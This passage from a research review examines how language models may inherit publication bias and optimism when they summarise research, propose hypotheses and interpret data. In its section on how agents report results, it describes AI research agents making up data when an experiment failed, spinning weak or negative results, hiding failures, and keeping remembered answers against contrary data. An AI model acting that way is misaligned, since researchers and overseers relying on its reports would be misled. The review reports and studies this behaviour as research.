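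The models also favoured largely the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how far each model's citation rate for each paper departed from chance, and one common pattern accounted for 68–73% of the variation across models. These departures correlated almost as strongly between models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70) as between models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83), so mixing models removes less than half of the excess concentration.

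Eight specialists chose from the same lists under the same limit, as a check on whether the favoured papers were simply the best ones to cite. On the 53 prompts they completed, the specialists gave the top tenth of papers 18.9% of their choices, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance, while the models gave it 24.5–31.9%. Unlike the specialists, the models also had to write, but their choices were still concentrated when they only had to pick papers.

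However, one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison mainly shows that one specialist had no strong, stable favourites among these papers. Alemohammad and colleagues found the same pattern without that person's answers, but only 12 prompts remained. The result shows that a competent reader need not share the models' preference, but it is little evidence of how specialists in general would choose.

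GPT-5 mini's preferences among papers depended mostly on what the papers were about. Alemohammad and colleagues tested the simplest version of the idea that models recognise famous papers from their abstracts. They had models reword all the titles and abstracts, then ran GPT-5 mini on the new versions. For the four rewrites that changed the wording and best preserved the meaning, its preferences were almost identical to the original ones (correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). In another test, they moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different invented author, year and set of competing papers, and the preference moved with the text. Part of the pattern was that all eleven models favoured core methods and theory over applications.

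The experiment therefore shows that the models have similar preferences, but not necessarily that they absorbed the papers' fame. A model might recognise a reworded paper by its central idea, or it might have learned from citation patterns what sort of work people cite. But different models could also judge citability similarly without having learned anything about these papers' reputations. Alemohammad and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

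Each model also concentrated its citations on some of the papers that the models had written themselves. These papers were not in any training text, so fame can't directly explain the concentration, although they may have carried over ideas from real papers. The correlation between models' citations fell from 0.68 for real papers to 0.20 for generated ones. A general sense of what makes a paper citable should have carried over better than that, so some of the agreement on real papers may depend on what the models had learned about the real literature. This evidence is only suggestive, since the generated papers could differ from real ones in many other ways.

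The invented authors and years accounted for about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's choices, and most of this came from the surnames, which carried no information about the papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity to names in GPT-4o, which chose papers with male pseudonyms too often when the list had unequal numbers of male and female names, but not when the numbers were equal.

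Choosing papers to cite is quite different from choosing a hypothesis about an attention head. But if explainers from different companies also tend to favor the same hypotheses, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How claims grow in retelling

In the history of induction heads, readers dropped the caveats from a cautious paper. Language models often do the same, even when given the source.

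Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

- it drops a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients;
- it changes the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample becomes a standing fact;
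- it turns a description into a recommendation.

For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the share of texts with a broad conclusion was 26–73 percentage points higher in the summaries than in the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's summary of the same article. Asking for accuracy made the overgeneralization worse. When ChatGPT-4o summarized medical abstracts, the share with a broad conclusion rose 45 points above the originals with a simple request and 60 points with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

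Claude models broadened claims least, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, so models don't inevitably broaden claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the broader claims were justified. Changing the tense is a fairly mild fault, and would be a poor test for interpretability papers, which usually report results in the present tense. Dropped quantities are more relevant, since "This head attends to the previous token in 42% of cases" can easily become "this is a previous-token head".

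A different problem arises when the original text already overstates its result, which medical researchers call spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that made the treatment sound helpful even though it had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. Earlier researchers had written a version of each abstract without spin. In one pair, the original concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective as" the alternative, and the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective".

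Twenty-two models rated how beneficial each treatment seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points in an earlier study, and it raised every model's ratings by more. Because the abstracts replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A", the models could not easily have relied on what they had read about the treatments. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of wording, because at least one rewritten abstract also added results that the original had left out.

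Many of the models could detect spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model reached 97%. But even models that scored above 80% were more influenced by spin in their ratings than human experts were. Recognising an overclaim and discounting it therefore seem to be separate skills, although Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce spin's influence on the ratings.

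Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models rated the treatments in these summaries 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. Because these three models were susceptible to spin, human readers might see a smaller difference.

Liu and colleagues found a similar drift when models wrote about earlier research. In the human papers, 19% of the citation sentences criticised the cited work or contrasted with it. In the models' replacements, the share was 10.7–17.2%. The models had only the neighbouring sentences and some details of the paper, which didn't always show that the missing sentence was critical. But defaulting to the most common kind of sentence would have raised the share of neutral sentences, whereas five of the six models raised the share of supportive ones. The models replaced criticism with support in 12.5–31.1%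 of cases and support with criticism in only 3.6–7.6%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed its tone.

These experiments show what models do with text in a prompt, and training on the same text could have different effects. The experiments bear on training indirectly, because people publish summaries and literature reviews that models helped to write, and later models train on some of them. If those texts drop caveats and soften criticism, later models will train on a more confident account of the research than the researchers gave.

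### The null result gap

Chauhan tries to put a number on how much more successful a literature looks than it is. The null result gap is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate:

Δ = P(presented as successful) − P(true or replicates)

For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 0.92. The second is about 0.36, because 36% of the results replicated when a large collaboration repeated 100 studies, so the gap is about 0.56. Chauhan also gives gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original hypothesis was false, so the true gap in psychology could be smaller.

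Chauhan then argues that AI systems for research widen the gap at three stages: when they retrieve papers, when they write about them, and when another model evaluates the result. Each stage gets a multiplier, and their product is the amplification index:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

The claim that such a system could amplify the distortion 2.18-fold comes from multiplying 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluation. Chauhan chose these multipliers and did not measure them in any system. The 1.4 draws on a finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, but that finding doesn't measure what search tools retrieve. Chauhan presents the 1.3 as lower than Peters and Chin-Yee's range of 26–73%, but that range is a percentage of summaries, not a multiplier. Even if it were treated as one, its low end would be 1.26, which is less than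 1.3. The 1.2 rests partly on AI judges' tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, which has no clear connection to positive results.

Chauhan points out that lower multipliers still give amplification, of 1.52 or 1.33. That follows from the definition, which requires every multiplier to be at least 1. Because of this requirement, the formula can't represent a stage that reduces the bias, such as an evaluator that notices a missing baseline. Chauhan also multiplies the index by the gap for psychology to get 1.22, although a difference between two shares can't be greater than 1. The index is a reasonable way to describe how small biases might compound, but the figure of 2.18 is an assumption.

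Nobody can yet calculate the gap between how often interpretability papers report positive results and how often those results hold up. Graichen and colleagues' counts of positive results give a rough estimate of the first rate for research on syntax. To estimate the second, researchers would have to try to replicate a large sample of published circuits and feature labels and count how many hold up, and no such project seems to exist.

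## Which hypotheses language models propose, and how they report results

A literature that mostly reports successes could affect both which hypotheses a language model chooses to test and how it writes up the results. The studies of hypothesis choice come from other sciences and from AI research in general. For write-ups, there is a first-hand account from interpretability, but it includes no counts.

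### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research question, background and hypotheses. Bao and colleagues discarded questions and background that came too close to the authors' answer. They then gave the rest to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed.

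The thousands of scientists in the title rated AI-written hypotheses about their own papers for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and whether they would pursue them. The result about AI saying no comes mainly from a separate analysis, which used a text classifier to count the models' and authors' hypotheses that predicted no effect, no relationship or no difference.

The count was meant to include only cases where the researcher expects no effect, not the formal null hypothesis that accompanies every statistical test. One paper studied how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The authors predicted no change, reasoning that such feelings are based on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other side, and o3 predicted that the effect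 would depend on how partisan they were.

Authors proposed at least one null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of cases where authors proposed one, none of the models did. The gap remained when models could read the paper's introduction. It also remained for 10,000 journal articles from 2026, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training. For those articles, the rate was 1.0% for authors and at most 0.35% for any model.

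Null hypotheses are so rare that even a model that proposed them as often as the authors did would predict some effect more than 99% of the time. The authors also had the advantage of knowing their preliminary results. Some researchers write their hypotheses after seeing the data, so some of the authors' null hypotheses may be findings rather than predictions.

Bao and colleagues left out the preprint server that hosts most machine-learning papers, partly because models may have memorised its contents. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability, where a null hypothesis might be that an attention head plays no part in a task, or that a neuron has no single meaning. Both are realistic, and an explainer that rarely considers them will tend to invent roles for components that have none.

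If researchers adopt models' hypotheses, the literature could end up with even fewer null results. In 38.9 million medical and social science papers, the share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing doesn't prove that language models caused the drop. When Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the rate of null statements didn't change, so AI editing alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

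### Ideas that connect existing work

Models also tend to propose a particular kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, extracted the main idea from each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier works behind it. Nine models then proposed ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the gap they addressed and the type of method they used.

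Only 12.1% of human ideas aimed to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1–64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The proposed methods mainly combined existing approaches in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5–38.7% of the models' ideas. In a closer analysis of two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 34% of their ideas were about integration, compared with 2% of human ideas. People proposed replacing one specific component in 9% of their ideas, compared with 1% for the models.

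The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the human ideas. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, their ideas for the same paper scored 0.83 on average. The human idea scored 0.72 against Qwen's and 0.78 against DeepSeek's. Some of the similarity between the models could come from style, although a language model had rewritten the human ideas in the same format.

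The instructions to find gaps across the papers provided encouraged models to make connections. But the preference persisted when Chen and colleagues reworded the instructions, and also when two of the models worked from summaries of the full papers. The human ideas came from different sources, because researchers also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and reviewers.

These models did not simply reproduce the mix of ideas in published research, where about 12% connect separate bodies of work. They also proposed null hypotheses less often than published authors did. If these biases come from the literature, training must exaggerate them. Bao and colleagues suggest that rare kinds of reasoning become even rarer as a model compresses its training text, but they did not test this directly.

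The two studies seem to disagree about whether extended reasoning makes models' ideas more varied. Bao and colleagues found that models without it proposed similar hypotheses, while the hypotheses of reasoning models varied about as much as those of human authors. Chen and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made ideas less varied, with the share that connected separate bodies of work rising from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

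Both results could be right, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. A model could propose a connection every time, but between very different things. Chen and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it uses the same model with and without reasoning, but it covers only two models.

Choosing explainers from different companies may not make the hypotheses much more varied. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from models made by the same company were no more alike than hypotheses from models made by different companies.

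### How ideas look before and after testing

An attractive hypothesis may do badly when tested. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared research ideas from natural language processing experts with ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, judged the AI ideas more novel.

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 43 of them to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

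| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), which may explain part of the drop, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

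The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing baselines and high computing costs. The ideas were all about prompting techniques, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the gap may be a different size for current systems. But a one-shot explainer stops at the stage where the AI ideas looked best, before anyone has tested its hypothesis.

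An interpretability agent has to choose which hypotheses are worth testing, and language models don't seem to judge hypotheses very well. Bao and colleagues found that the correlation between models' ratings and scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The scientists gave some hypotheses very low scores, while the models rated nearly all of them as fairly good. Encouraging the models to use the whole scale made little difference.

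Models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.3 and the authors' hypotheses 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. The scientists rated only AI-written hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether the models were wrong. Si and colleagues' human reviewers also rated AI ideas as more novel before anyone tried them.

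Models that judge research may also prefer certain topics. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from life-science journals. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells than to work on surveys, patients and students. Gemma 3 27B favoured different topics, including machine learning. Real differences in quality could explain one model's preferences but not both, so at least one model must be biased. The study doesn't show where the bias comes from.

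### How agents report their results

The account from interpretability is Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, in which an interpretability company describes several months of using agents in its research. Its researchers found the agents "biased toward optimism" in several ways:

- When a bug or a failed download blocked an experiment, agents sometimes made up data.
- They put a positive spin on negative results. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", although guessing can produce that score on a balanced yes-or-no task. Agents also emphasised the one input in 100 that had worked.
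- They mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting 100% accuracy from faulty code.

Goodfire's observations come from practitioners' experience, and it does not report how often each problem occurred or how many experiments went well. Striking failures are also easier to remember than routine successes. The observations are still useful evidence that these failures can happen in interpretability work.

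Made-up data is the reporting problem most relevant to inherited bias. In Goodfire's example, an agent couldn't download a dataset, so it decided to plot "the final log-linear trend that we'd expect to see", using its expectation in place of evidence. Goodfire doesn't say whether that expectation came from published research, but the literature would be an obvious source of expectations about a well-studied question.

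One of Goodfire's successes is also hard to interpret. Its agent was looking for interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and found one that responds to regions containing ribosomal RNA. The Evo 2 preprint had already described the same feature. The agent plotted where the feature activates, so it had evidence for its finding. But if the preprint was in the agent's training text, it may have guided the search, and Goodfire doesn't mention testing this.

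The best source for counts of similar behaviour covers other sciences. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, each a language model combined with the software that runs it, on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. Another agent audited all 800 runs by comparing the reports with the code, logs and data. It agreed well but imperfectly with human experts on the 50 runs they also checked (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

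The audit found overclaiming or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs. In 52.4%, the agent presented a bug, statistical noise or a side effect of its own code as a finding. In 82.5%, it noticed a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it.

One agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement in detecting objects in images, but the detector's score had only risen from 0.015 to 0.15, and a usable detector needs a score well above 0.5. Another agent opened its abstract with the claim that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, even though the agent had called this result "uninterpretable" in its own review because the neural network had barely learned anything.

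These figures don't show that agents overclaim more than people do, because Fei and colleagues audited only agents. They also counted hiding failed attempts as overclaiming, and people often leave failed attempts out of their papers too, as when an interpretability paper describes only the final version of a circuit.

Fei and colleagues also describe a case of confirmation bias, which they define as focusing on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counterevidence. An agent reported that its hypothesis was refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had generated. It considered whether the data might be unrealistically difficult, but dismissed the possibility with weak arguments, even though a model had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data. The agent was defending a negative conclusion, so at least in this case the problem was attachment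 to a conclusion it had already reached, not a preference for positive results.

### Possible causes of the optimism

There are at least three explanations for why models favour positive hypotheses and favourable reports, and they make different predictions:

- *The literature:* Models may learn from published papers that most ideas succeed. If so, the bias should already be present in base models, which have only been trained to predict text. It should be stronger in fields that publish fewer negative results, and it should shrink when the training text includes more failed experiments.
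- *Later training:* Developers train base models further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which can reward pleasing or finished-looking work. In that case, base models should be less biased than the versions that people use.
- *The prompt:* A request can imply that only a positive result will do. The bias should then shrink when the prompt makes clear that a null hypothesis or a failed experiment is an acceptable answer.

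Among these studies, Bao and colleagues' comes closest to separating the explanations. It compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses than its base model, and the tuned version of Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, as the later-training explanation predicts. But the tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern. But the drops in the first two models are large, so later training probably matters for some models. Null hypotheses are so rare that each comparison may depend on a few dozen cases or fewer. Comparing base models with human authors on the same questions would also help, because if both proposed null hypotheses equally often, the literature would be an unlikely cause.

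The prompt could have contributed too. Bao and colleagues asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses. Given publication bias, a model could reasonably take "publishable" as a reason to avoid predicting a null result. The study varied how much background the models received, but that doesn't test the effect of the word "publishable". Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting would solve the problem, because models barely changed their ratings when encouraged to use extreme scores. That evidence is about rating hypotheses, so it may not apply to proposing them.

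Fei and colleagues' results don't distinguish between the three explanations either. Overclaiming was among the ten most common failures for every model, which fits all three explanations because the models' training data probably includes much of the same literature, their developers train them in similar ways, and they all received the same kind of task.

The frequency of made-up results varied much more between models. The audit found them in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max, although both models ran in the same software. Differences in pretraining data seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. Fei and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in capability, and later training could also be responsible.

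The different kinds of optimism may therefore have different causes. Training that rewards finished answers gives a model a reason to invent data when a download fails, and published papers give it no obvious reason to do so. Positive spin is easier to trace to the literature, since a model could learn it from one-sided abstracts like those McGreivy and Hakim found.

Goodfire and Fei et al. both emphasise another cause, the lack of an external check. Agents can test software, but they have no comparable way to tell that a research conclusion is wrong, or when to accept a null result. Goodfire uses critic agents to catch some of these errors. The lack of a check explains why optimistic errors survive, but not why the errors are optimistic.

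*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes an experiment to test the literature explanation but doesn't run it. Researchers would take 200–500 completed clinical trials, show models only what was known when each trial began, and ask how likely the trial was to succeed. They would then compare the answers with the real outcomes. If models gave failed trials high chances of success, the paper would treat this as a sign that they had inherited the literature's positive bias.

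That experiment could show that models are too optimistic, but later training or the prompt could produce the same result. Models might also remember some of the trial results, which would hide any optimism. The paper also suggests a better test of the cause, which is to compare medical subfields. If publication bias is responsible, models should make the largest errors in the subfields where published results most exaggerate the real success rate.

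Such a comparison is possible in medicine because trial registries record many studies before anyone knows the results. To make one in interpretability, researchers would have to record their hypotheses about heads, features and circuits before testing them, and keep the ones that failed.

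## When what a model has read competes with the data

An explainer that starts from a familiar hypothesis can still reach the right answer if the data are clear enough. The more strongly it expected the familiar answer, the clearer the data must be. Researchers have studied this conflict between expectation and data mostly in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, rather than in interpretability.

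### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. For two competing explanations, it says:

odds after an experiment = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The prior odds are the odds before the experiment, and an explainer's prior odds come partly from its literature prior.

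Suppose an explainer studying an attention head starts with odds of 20 to 1 for a familiar explanation over a rival, and one of the two must be right. Each experiment gives a result that is eight times as probable under the rival. After one experiment, the odds are 20/8, or 2.5 to 1, so the familiar explanation still has a probability of 0.71. After a second, the rival has a probability of 0.76. If the starting odds had been only 2 to 1, one experiment would have given the rival a probability of 0.80.

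| Starting odds for the familiar explanation | Rival's probability at the start | After one experiment | After two experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

An explainer that keeps the familiar explanation after one contrary result may still be taking the data into account. If that explanation is right for 20 out of every 21 similar heads, keeping it is the best choice. A strong prior is a fault only when the published literature has made the explanation seem more common than it is.

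Publication bias could make a familiar explanation seem to hold more often than it does. If researchers tested the explanation on many attention heads and found that it held for two out of every three, the odds in its favor would be 2 to 1. If they published every success but only a tenth of the failures, the odds in the published record would be 20 to 1.

An inflated prior matters more when the evidence is weak. In the example, it adds one experiment. But if each result favours the rival by only 1.5 to 1, the rival needs eight experiments to overtake the familiar explanation when the prior odds against it are 20 to 1, compared with two when they are 2 to 1. A one-shot explainer may never get that much evidence. If the explainer never considers the rival, more data may not help, which is one reason to worry about how rarely models propose null hypotheses.

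Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, writes the same rule with logarithms, so that the evidence and the prior are added instead of multiplied. The rule is a standard for judging a language model's answers, not a description of how the model produces them, and Chauhan does not claim to know the model's internal prior odds. Researchers can still change the data and see whether the answer changes too.

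### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind. It used a benchmark of 193 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. AI agents get the data from a study, write code to analyse it, and choose an answer. Zhang and Li kept 18 questions for which a single statistic, calculated from the supplied data, pointed to the right answer.

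They then made three altered versions of the data for each question:

- *Intact:* They shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, so the data still supported the original answer.
- *Withdrawn:* They removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- *Reversed:* They edited the data to support a different option, for example by swapping the measurements of two genes.

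They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They rewrote all the files, including the originals, in the same format because file names and stored summaries could also have revealed an edit.

For one benchmark question, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 had to name the gene marker that a study of the hamstring tendon had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The answer is PECAM1, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

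Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, gives credit only when an agent meets three conditions:

- it answers correctly with the original data;
- it changes its answer, or states that the data can't support one, when the evidence is missing;
- it switches to the newly supported option when the evidence points the other way.

All 16 runs answered the PECAM1 question correctly with the original data, but only five followed the reversed data and only three met all the conditions. Accuracy was therefore 100%, and evidence-grounded accuracy was 19%.

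Across the 18 questions, agents running three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate with only the question and some background, so the data added just 12 percentage points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Two GPT-5.6 models had similar results, with accuracy of 94% and 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy of 35% and 33%. Random variation doesn't explain the drop, because the Claude agents' answers on the intact version matched their original answers 98% of the time, as often as answers from two runs on the same data matched each other.

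Some of the failures are less serious than they look. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. The format required them to pick an option. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. An agent could also use the remaining data to rule out the other three options, which is a legitimate use of evidence that the measure does not count.

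Reversed evidence is a stronger test, because the data support a particular wrong answer. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in about 30%. Adding the "insufficient" option helped much less in this condition.

Keeping the original answer can still be reasonable. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a well-known marker of the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It concluded that the RHO column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. Zhang and Li had moved the RHO measurements, so Claude was right to distrust them. Keeping the original answer can also be reasonable for the PECAM1 question, because it is about what researchers used in a past study, and changing the data doesn't change that.

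But these excuses don't apply to most of the failures, since most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals also looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, and agents followed those only slightly more often (67%).

The most accurate agents were not the best grounded. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly with the original data but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answered 87% correctly and had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that evidence was missing. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires such a statement, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. With only six agents, the reversed ranking could also be due to chance.

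Language models used as judges did not detect the problem by default. Zhang and Li gave a judge the original answer and a record of the agent's work, without saying that the data might have changed. A run that followed the reversed data outscored one that didn't with probability 0.12. This rose to 0.83 when they told the judge that matching the expected answer was not enough. A judge that compares an explanation with a published one could make the same mistake if the published explanation is wrong.

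### What changed when the gene names disappeared

Agents might keep the original answer because they remember it, or because they analyse the altered data badly. To test which, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. The measurements stayed the same, so an agent could still find the answer by analysis.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
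| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Without data, the agents' accuracy fell almost to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. With data, they were nearly as accurate as before, so they had already been able to do the analysis. But they now followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The GPT agents changed in much the same way.

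This is the best evidence that a model's prior knowledge can outweigh data it is able to analyse. But gene names also help an agent decide what to check and give it reason to suspect that a file is wrong. An agent that sees only codes can't notice that a rod-cell gene is active in cones, so some of the increase probably came from removing justified suspicion. Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

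One of their other comparisons doesn't fit this explanation. If remembered answers kept agents from following the data, agents should have followed reversed evidence less often when they could answer correctly without data. They followed it in 62% of those cases and 57% of the others. But this comparison is weak, because it included only three questions that the agents could rarely answer without data. They followed every reversal on two of these questions and none on the third, which had a second defensible analysis.

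The study also covers only 18 questions from one field, and Zhang and Li had to build and check each altered file by hand. They also tried four synthetic genetics problems, which gave agents little to remember. There, the agents' answers changed in step with the altered data 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%), but few of their answers were accurate in the first place.

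The experiment's main limitation as evidence of inherited bias is that the remembered answers were correct. It shows that an explanation can stay the same when the data change, but this is only one of the two conditions for inheriting a bias. Nobody gave the agents a question on which the published answer was wrong and the data were right. Interpretability researchers have run a partial counterpart to the withdrawal test, replacing circuit data with noise.

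### Familiar and altered laws of physics

Chauhan designed an experiment to cover that missing case, using simulated worlds in which a familiar law of physics either holds or has a slightly different form. In an altered world, for example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The agent sees a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to find the law. If it does worse in the altered worlds than in matching familiar ones, its knowledge of physics may be getting in the way.

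Chauhan planned 60 trials, with five familiar and five altered worlds for each of six kinds of system. At the time of the paper, Chauhan had attempted 23 and scored 22, two in familiar worlds and 20 in altered ones. The agent found the right law in both familiar worlds and in five of the altered ones. Two control trials are far too few for a comparison, and Chauhan doesn't claim to have shown an effect of prior knowledge. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to identify each altered law.

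The results for individual laws don't suggest a simple effect of familiarity either. The agent recovered the altered law of gravity in four of five trials, even though the inverse-square law is probably the most famous of the set. It recovered the altered law of drag, a fluid's resistance to a moving object, in only one of five trials, and the altered spring law in none.

In one of the drag trials, a prior does seem to have outweighed the data. The familiar law makes drag proportional to speed, while the altered law made it proportional to speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's fit gave a power of about 1.54, but the agent chose the familiar law for its simplicity. A preference for simple laws needn't come from the literature, and it often helps. Chauhan describes scientific priors as useful for searching through many possible laws, rather than as a defect.

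The wrong drag law still passed both of Chauhan's prediction tests, with errors of 0.02 and 0.08, under the limit of 0.10. All five altered-drag trials passed these tests, although only one produced the right law. An explanation can therefore predict well and still be wrong, and the same could be true of a label that predicts a neuron's activations.

### Contrary evidence that agents don't use

Agents can also fail to use contrary evidence when they have no published answer to remember. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms with networks of 20 invented genes. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Agents could run up to 31 experiments before naming the fault, and then had to propose a treatment.

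Claude Opus 4.6, the best of seven models, successfully treated all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere in the network, much as an edit to a language model can succeed in a layer that didn't store the original fact.

In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one other fault could explain the initial symptoms, but an available experiment could rule it out. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of sessions on these organisms, usually long before they gave a diagnosis. Yet only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. In one session, three results counted against gene G008, but the agent still blamed it after 14 more experiments.

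Gogleva and colleagues then tested where the reasoning failed by giving models recorded evidence with different amounts of help. When given one decisive result and the outcome predicted for each of two possible faults, six of the seven models were almost always right. They scored 88–100% when given a full experimental log with the predictions, but their scores fell to 51–74% when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

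In terms of Bayes' rule, these models had trouble with the likelihood ratio, not the prior. An explainer faces the same task when it must work out which attention pattern, or which effect of removing a head, each hypothesis predicts. If it gets those predictions wrong, it can misread contrary evidence even if it has no bias toward the published explanation.

The models also made the opposite error. When a result was too noisy to favour either fault, they usually picked the one whose prediction was slightly closer. They correctly called such results uninformative only 30–53% of the time.

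Using real gene names made no difference in a related experiment with the same simulated organisms. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Li's result, because the networks were artificial and nothing a model had read about real genes could help it identify the faulty one.

There are larger counts, but they are weaker evidence about causes. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas and analysed the reasoning in a sample of those runs. In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent collected evidence but did not use it. In 26%, the agent revised a belief after evidence had refuted it.

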